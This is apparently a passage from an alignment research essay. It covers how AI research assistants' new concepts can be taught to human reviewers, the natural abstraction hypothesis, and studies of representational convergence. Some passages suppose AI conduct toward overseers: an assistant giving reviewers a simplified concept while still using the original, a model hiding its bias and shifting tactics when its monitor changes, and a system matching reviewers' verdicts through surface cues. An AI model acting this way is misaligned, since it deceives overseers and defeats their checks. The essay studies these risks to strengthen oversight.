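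An AAR could propose all five concepts at once for reviewers to learn as a package. This would save a lot of time, but if the first concept turned out to be wrong, most of the work on the other four would be wasted. Reviewers could also prioritize concepts that many others depend on and those that a safety assessment needs.

An easier solution is to reject more proposals before people spend time on them. A filter that removed half of the 40 would stop the backlog from growing, and the filters in the AlphaZero study were far stricter. Testing the proposals' predictions would eliminate some, and a machine student could screen others.

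Concepts continue to take up time after they are admitted, because new reviewers have to learn them. After a year, the reviewers in the example know 240 concepts. A new colleague who needs only three hours for each would spend 720 hours catching up, or 18 weeks of full-time study. Unless the developer regularly retires concepts that nobody uses, it may end up with a vocabulary that only its longest-serving reviewers understand.

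### How the procedure could fail

Screening for teachable concepts may discard the most important ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only for concepts with a simple linear form and that others may exist. A developer that screens concepts with a machine student also won't know what it has lost. It could keep the rejected concepts available for free search, and each year it could pick a few at random and give reviewers much longer to learn them. If reviewers master several and find them useful, the screening is too strict.

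An AAR could also simplify a concept so that people can learn it, but keep using the original itself. If the two versions agree on 95% of ordinary cases, a test with 20 random cases will contain one disagreement on average, and more than a third of such tests will contain none. To find harder cases, the examiner can have a separate agent sort several thousand examples using only the written definition, then build the test from those the AAR sorts differently.

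People can feel that they understand a concept without being able to use it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. The ratings fell after people tried to write step-by-step explanations of how the devices worked. People were much better at judging whether they knew facts, such as the names of capital cities, or procedures, such as how to bake biscuits. An AAR's concept will often be part of an explanation of how a model works, so reviewers may overrate their understanding of it too. Asking reviewers to write out an explanation should expose some of this overconfidence, but the developer should count only test results as evidence of understanding. The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice", but they still missed more than half of the new puzzles.

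Early concepts may bias the choice of later ones. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players have fixed ideas about which concepts are relevant to which positions, and that AlphaZero is more flexible because it never learned them. Reviewers who have spent a year on one family of concepts will probably find the next concept easier if it belongs to the same family, and AARs trained on past approvals will offer them more concepts from that family. The mathematical agents of Tsoukalas and colleagues similarly became locked in by the pieces they had stored. A developer could reduce the bias by not showing one team of AARs the list of admitted concepts, and by teaching concepts to two groups of reviewers in different orders. Both measures take time, and the developer in the example doesn't have enough reviewer-hours for a second group.

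A developer with a year's backlog and a rival about to release a better model will also be tempted to make the test easier. Lowering the pass mark from 17 out of 20 to 14 raises a guesser's chance of passing from about one in 800 to one in 17. If reviewers can also take the test five times, with new cases each time, a guesser's chance of passing rises to about one in four. The developer should therefore fix the pass mark and the number of attempts in advance, like the time budget, and have the test run by people who don't answer to the research team.

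The same pressure makes a concept harder to withdraw. Once 60 reports rely on type K, withdrawing it means rechecking all 60, which gives staff a reason to explain away a failed prediction. Provisional approval should therefore expire after six months unless reviewers pass a new test and the AAR's predictions hold on the latest model.

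## Whether humans and AI systems converge on the same concepts

A developer would have few concepts to teach its reviewers if AARs formed the same concepts as people in the first place. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts roughly that. John Wentworth, who has worked on the hypothesis for several years, divides it into three claims:

1. The world abstracts well. A short summary of a complicated system can leave out nearly all the detail and still predict how the system affects things far away.
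2. Many different kinds of mind find the same summaries.
3. These are the summaries that people use in everyday thought and language.

Few people dispute the first claim. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each of its hairs moves, because noise soon drowns out the effect of a single hair. A dog chasing the cat would need the same two facts. This example illustrates the main argument for the second claim, which is that even minds with different goals mostly have to predict the same things.

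The second claim also implies that the useful summaries are distinct from one another. For example, a mind could track a spinning gear's speed and temperature separately, or track any of infinitely many mixtures of the two, such as three times the speed plus twice the temperature. According to the hypothesis, hardly any mind tracks such mixtures.

If all three claims hold for the concepts that alignment research needs, AARs would already share their reviewers' concepts, so confinement would be unnecessary. Goals that people state in their own terms would also keep their meaning through an ontology shift.

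In a weaker version of the hypothesis, Chan and colleagues point out, each mind may learn only some of the natural concepts. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will pick it up from a few examples. If AARs' new concepts are like snow, humans can learn them but don't understand them yet, so a developer would still have to teach them to its reviewers. The developer would have much less reason to fear alien concepts, although Chan and colleagues add that a larger mind may track more detail than a human brain can handle.

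### The natural latent theorem

The best mathematical support for the hypothesis comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. A latent is a variable that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and each explains them with a latent of their own. The theorem uses three conditions:

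- Agreement on predictions: Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: once an agent knows the latent, learning X₁ tells it nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: the agent can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A natural latent is a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy, as the temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately does. We can measure the temperature in either half of the container, and once we know it, the positions of the molecules on the left don't help us predict those on the right.

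The theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent mediates, and the two agree on predictions, then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. Anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent could therefore compute hers, whatever concepts Bob uses. This is because Bob's latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice can work out her latent from either one alone, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's latent must contain it.

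Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more from it. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂, which makes it redundant.

### Three coin tosses

A small example shows what the theorem guarantees. Suppose a chatbot talks to two customers. Let c record whether the developer has told it to push a certain product, an instruction that applies to both conversations. Let a record whether the first customer is in a hurry, and b whether the second one is. The three variables are independent, and each is true with probability one half. The first conversation reveals X₁ = (c, a) and the second reveals X₂ = (c, b).

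| Latent | Mediates? | Readable from X₁? | Readable from X₂? | Natural? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (c, a) | yes | yes | no | no |
| (c, b) | yes | no | yes | no |
| a | no | yes | no | no |

The latent c is natural because either conversation reveals it and the two share nothing else. The latent (c, a) also mediates, because it includes everything in X₁. But it isn't redundant, since the second conversation contains no information about whether the first customer was in a hurry.

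Now suppose Bob uses (c, b). He can compute c by ignoring b. He can't compute (c, a), because his latent contains no information about a. He lacks exactly one bit, the amount of information in a fair coin toss.

The theorem applies in both directions between people and an AAR. If people use c and the AAR uses (c, a), the AAR can compute the human concept, so a goal stated in terms of c still has a clear meaning for it. If the AAR uses c and people use (c, b), people can compute the AAR's concept. If the AAR uses (c, a) and people use (c, b), they share c, but people lack a and the AAR lacks b.

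For a concept to carry over between people and the AAR, in either direction, the concept must be natural and the receiving side must be able to explain everything the two parts of the world share. In alignment research, people often lack such a complete explanation, so the AAR's concepts may not carry over to them. For example, nobody has a latent that accounts for everything a model's behaviour in tests has in common with its behaviour after deployment.

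Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They illustrate its main step with a coin whose bias could be anything between 0 and 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The two results usually match. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

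### Where the theorem stops

An AAR is useful partly because it predicts better than people do, but doing so breaks the agreement condition. Suppose the reviewers haven't realised that the developer's instruction applies to both conversations. They think the chatbot decides separately each time, as if by tossing a coin. Their model treats the conversations as independent, so it has no latent from which anyone could compute c. An AAR that has discovered c can always predict from the first conversation whether the chatbot will push the product in the second, while the reviewers will be right half the time. So the theorem offers no guarantee for a new discovery of this kind, which is what a developer would hope to get from an unconfined AAR.

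If AARs predict better than people, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives more support to the hope that AARs will retain counterparts of human concepts than to the hope that people already have counterparts of the AARs' concepts. The theorem requires the agents to agree only about X₁ and X₂, so they may disagree about everything else. General relativity predicts better than Newton's theory of gravity, but the two agree closely about falling apples, so a natural concept that Newton used for apples should have a counterpart in Einstein's theory.

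Natural latents are also not guaranteed to exist. Suppose c records whether a model is deceptive, we think both answers are equally likely, and each of two transcripts indicates the right answer 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, c mediates between the transcripts. But someone who reads only one transcript still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about c. The theorem adds the 0.47 bits for each transcript, so it guarantees only that someone who knows another mediating latent will have at most 0.94 bits of uncertainty about c. This guarantee is nearly worthless, since someone who knows nothing about c has one bit of uncertainty.

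More evidence can fix this. If we replace the single transcripts with two batches of 25, and the errors are still independent, the majority in each batch will be wrong less than one time in a million. The latent c is then almost perfectly natural. So a concept that leaves many separate traces in the world is more likely to be natural than one that leaves few.

The answer can also depend on how we divide up the world. Chan and colleagues describe two particles that are always on the same side of a line, say both near +10 or both near −10. The position of either particle reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But we could also describe the system by the particles' midpoint and the distance between them. Then only the midpoint reveals the side, so the side is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that the world has a preferred division, because causes act locally in space and time. One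 of his critics answered that physicists regularly describe particles by their centre of mass. It is even less obvious how to divide a neural network's internal state into parts.

The objection that matters most for confinement is that a concept can be a function of other concepts and still be hard to explain in terms of them. The product of two 300-digit primes determines the primes, so the two descriptions contain the same information. But nobody can recover the primes from the product in practice. Chan and colleagues make this point with functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and Wentworth agreed with the criticism. An AAR's concept might likewise be a function of human concepts and still be alien, because no reviewer could compute it or learn it in ten hours.

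Finally, the theorem describes what follows if an agent has a natural latent, but doesn't show that minds will learn one. Wentworth and Lorell suggest two reasons why they might. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, which should suit a mind with limited capacity. It also contains everything that is redundant, which should suit a mind that can't rely on any single observation. These reasons are plausible but informal. In 2023, Chan and colleagues objected that no theorem implied that different minds learn the same concepts, and that existing results often held only in an infinite limit. The 2025 theorem answers the second objection, since it covers finite and approximate cases, but the first still stands.

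### Pictures and captions

Most of the recent evidence on whether minds converge on the same concepts comes from comparing neural networks with one another. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow and learn from more data, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, whether they learn from text, pictures or sound. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

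Huh and colleagues tested this on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model processed only the pictures, and a language model only the captions. For each picture, the researchers found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with the language model, and scored each picture by the fraction of the ten that matched. More capable language models had higher average scores, although they had not been trained on pictures.

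Later work has weakened this result. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. Wider models, which represent each input with more numbers, score as more similar by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models, which have more layers, have more opportunities to match by chance.

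To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures and captions no longer belonged together, and measured the similarity again many times. They took as their threshold τ a score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, and computed

corrected score = (score − τ) ÷ (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ.

If two models score 0.55 and the threshold is 0.40, the corrected score is 0.25.

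Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For a common measure that compares the overall arrangement of all the items, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure based on nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are.

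Even this agreement may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that a collection of 1,024 pictures contains few close neighbours, so two models may both match one car with another because nothing more similar is available. With millions of pictures, the vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

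When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that used the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections. Agreement between vision and language also persisted when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten items. So both kinds of model place a car closer to other cars than to a teapot, but they differ in which cars they place closest together.

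Short captions leave out a lot of visual detail, which could explain the difference. Koepke and colleagues therefore tried captions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose at first but stopped rising between 100 and 250 words. Vision and language models then agreed only 51–58% as well as two vision models did, by a measure that compares the whole ordering of similarities.

Researchers disagree about whether agreement between vision and language models still grows as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, recent models no longer follow the trend Huh and colleagues reported. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but that agreement between vision and language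 remains far below agreement between models of the same kind.

AARs need fine distinctions more than coarse ones. A person and an AAR might agree on exactly which transcripts are sycophantic but disagree about which two are most alike. That disagreement would affect which training examples Overlap Density chooses, because it chooses them partly by their nearest neighbours.

### Whether shared concepts do the same work

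Two networks could organize their representations of inputs in similar ways but use them differently. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examines how representations affect a model's output. It uses the Jacobian lens, a technique that appears to come from work on verbalizable representations that Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the change to the model's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce that word, now or later in the text.

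The study found that these directions mostly match between vision and language models once one set is rotated to line up with the other. The researchers also took a word's direction from a language model that had seen only text, rotated it and added it to one region of a picture inside a second model. The second model's output then named a different object in that region. This is stronger evidence of shared concepts than a similarity score, because the direction functioned the same way in another model. But the lens starts from a list of words or labels that people supplied, so it can show that models share the concepts people have words for, but not how many other concepts the models have.

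*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a comparison of language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 means identical arrangements, the trained models had an average similarity of 0.612, while untrained models with random settings had 0.864. The study concludes that training makes models less alike, and that the similarity comes from the statistics of language and a common design. It likens language models to mammals, whose brains detect edges in much the same way but plan and act very differently. Gröger and colleagues found that this similarity measure rises with a model's width, so the exact figures deserve some caution. If the comparison with mammals is right, however, an AAR could represent a transcript much as another model does but draw different conclusions from it.

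Similarity scores also don't show what the shared representations are about. Suppose two networks respond strongly to cats and to foxes at dusk. They may share the concept of a cat and mistake the foxes for cats, or they may share a concept that covers both animals. Their similarity scores would be the same either way. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that, without a way to settle such questions, the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking accidental correlation for representation. An examiner could partly settle this case using a standard test of understanding, which is to check whether the networks draw conclusions about foxes that are true only of cats.

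All of these studies compare machines with other machines, but the question of confinement depends on whether machines share concepts with people. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) comes closer to addressing this, reporting that what vision and language models have in common reflects subtle distinctions that also appear in human judgements. This is modest support for the third claim of the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for scenes that people can photograph and describe in a sentence. Alignment researchers more often need concepts for things that nobody can photograph, such as a model's reasons for refusing a request.

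### The influence of human data

Networks may converge on the same concepts because there is only one good way to summarize the world, or because they all learned from people. Language models learn from human writing, and vision models learn from pictures that people chose to take, often of things they have names for. Koepke and colleagues say the coarse agreement they found is what one would expect "from overlapping internet data". If this is the whole explanation, the studies show that models have picked up human concepts, but not that any mind would develop the same ones.

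A developer could fairly say that the cause of this agreement doesn't matter for today's AARs, which learned from human text and have mostly produced ideas that are easy to understand. But the cause matters for future AARs. If the agreement comes from shared data, it should weaken as AARs learn less from human text and more from rewards for their own experiments, whereas it should last if it comes from the world itself.

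Researchers need systems that learned without human examples, such as AlphaZero, to tell the two apart. Chan and colleagues cite AlphaZero's rediscovery of human chess concepts as evidence for natural abstractions, but the new concepts that Schut and colleagues found in it are a counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis. The grandmasters' progress fits the weaker version for at least some of these concepts.

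Other evidence is mixed too. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which small networks learned different representations of the same mathematical task, even when they had the same design and received the data in the same order. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and monkeys all have cells that respond to lines at a particular angle, but these cells form a pinwheel pattern in some mammals' brains and not in others. Broad features seem to recur more reliably than details, as in the comparison of pictures and captions.

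A direct test for AARs would be to train some copies of a model further on human research papers and others only on the scores of their own experiments. Researchers could then teach people the concepts each group uses and compare how long it takes. If the second group's concepts took longer to teach as training went on, the developer would know it couldn't count on convergence.

### Quantum fields and the absent philosopher

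In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky to this question. He thinks Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects advanced AI to have concepts utterly unlike ours, at least where it matters. Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is right about this at roughly 10–20%. He writes that if Yudkowsky is right, a 99% probability of catastrophe would be entirely reasonable.

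He argues that a faithful translation of a human concept into such a system's terms might be extremely long. Training would have to be very precise to instil the concept, and a slightly wrong version could fail badly once a powerful system optimised for it. Instructions would also fail, because the words in them would mean something else to the system. Under this assumption, confining an AAR's reports to familiar terms would achieve little.

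One commenter objected that a system with no access to human concepts would have no access to human science either. It couldn't learn about electrons from our books and would have to repeat centuries of experiments. Current AARs read the alignment literature and build on published methods, so any mismatch between their concepts and ours is partial.

Other commenters debated an extreme case, in which an AI models the world entirely with quantum field theory. In this theory the basic objects are fields, and people and companies are just complicated patterns in them. The optimist thought that it wouldn't matter what concepts such a system used internally. It could still follow an instruction like "optimise this company in a way we would accept", because it could predict how a person would answer any question about what counts as the company or as acceptance. Wentworth answered that the system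 would still pursue the goal as it understood it in its own terms.

Another commenter explained how this could go wrong. A system trained to predict a philosopher's judgements might model his beliefs, but it might instead predict the sound waves in the part of the room where he usually sits, or the contents of the computer memory that stores his books. All of these methods give the same answers during training. If the system learned to predict the sound waves, it will continue to do so after the philosopher leaves the room, when they no longer have anything to do with moral philosophy.

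The optimist replied that this was the familiar problem of a model failing to generalise, and that someone could always be there to check. The other commenter answered that the system does generalise, just not in the way people wanted, and that nobody can watch everything a deployed system does. He conceded that no real computer could model people as quantum fields. This concession matters because the natural abstraction hypothesis is about minds with limited capacity, which have to summarise.

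The example is still useful because the same thing could happen on a smaller scale. An AAR that has learned to predict its reviewers' verdicts could sort every test case as they would without using their concept. It might rely on wording that reviewers tend to mark as deceptive. The difference would appear only in cases the reviewers never see or cases unlike any they have judged. An examiner should therefore compare the AAR with people on cases where the usual clues are misleading, such as a lie told in friendly, precise language.

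### Deception, corrigibility and values

Yudkowsky's own position seems less sweeping than the one Wentworth attributes to him. In a comment under the post, apparently by Yudkowsky, the writer says he wouldn't be surprised to find that an AI has distinct thoughts about electrons, because those are part of the natural world that any predictor has to model. He expects more differences in concepts about actions, and the greatest differences in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". Whether something is easy to understand depends on the mind trying to understand it, and an AI that has no experience of effort may not have the concept at all.

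By this standard, deception is probably a mixed case. Whether a chatbot's statement is false depends on the world, and another system could in principle learn from the chatbot's behaviour and internal states whether it believes the statement. However, whether a true but selective answer counts as deceptive depends more on what people expect from one another.

If "deceptive" were a natural latent for a model, we could tell from either of two large batches of its transcripts whether the model is deceptive, and once we knew that it was, the batches would have nothing else in common. "Deceptive" probably fails the second condition. The loan model that Smith and colleagues discuss may have hidden its bias by strategy or by habit. If it changes tactics when the monitor changes in the first batch, we can expect it to do so in the second, which we couldn't predict from knowing only that the model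 is deceptive. A finer pair of concepts, such as planned and habitual deception, might do better. People can understand both, so in this case the natural concepts could be learnable even though the everyday one isn't natural.

Approximate agreement may also be less reassuring than it sounds. In the earlier example, the signal D and the human judges each flagged 100 of 1,000 transcripts, and 90 were flagged by both. Someone who knows only whether D flagged a transcript has about 0.13 bits of uncertainty about the judges' verdict, close to the guarantee for Carol's coin. Yet training against D left 40 deceptive transcripts. A small average error on today's transcripts is weak evidence about what will happen once an optimiser starts to exploit the difference between the two concepts, because the optimiser changes which transcripts are common.

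Wentworth writes that Yudkowsky hopes corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, might turn out to be simple enough to translate even into a very alien ontology. Yet the comment apparently by Yudkowsky lists corrigibility, together with human values, among the heavily reflective concepts. A system that stops when someone presses a button satisfies a simple version of corrigibility. But a corrigible system should also avoid manipulating the person who decides whether to press the button, and the line between informing and manipulating people depends on how human minds work.

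Several commenters thought this made such concepts complicated but still accessible. One argued that "easy to understand" is shorthand for a set of facts about the speaker, which an outsider could learn, as a biologist can learn what an animal finds frightening. Another expected any AI that predicts people well to represent their values explicitly, because it is efficient to predict people by treating them as if they pursue goals. He added that this gives no reason to expect the AI to share those values. If he is right, an AAR will probably have some version of these concepts, and researchers may be able to find it by examining the AAR's internal states.

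Many other terms in alignment research, such as agency, optimisation and modularity, refer to abstract structures. Chan and colleagues note that these seem closer to mathematical concepts than to physical ones such as trees, and that the theory of natural abstractions doesn't directly cover mathematical concepts. Nobody has yet tested whether people and AI systems converge on concepts such as agency, and the studies of pictures and captions give little evidence either way.

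If reflective concepts are the ones least likely to be shared, AI systems may not share the concept "human-legible", because it depends on what human minds find easy. An AAR told to use only legible concepts might misjudge which concepts are legible without intending to break the rule. The legibility tests avoid this problem because people take them.
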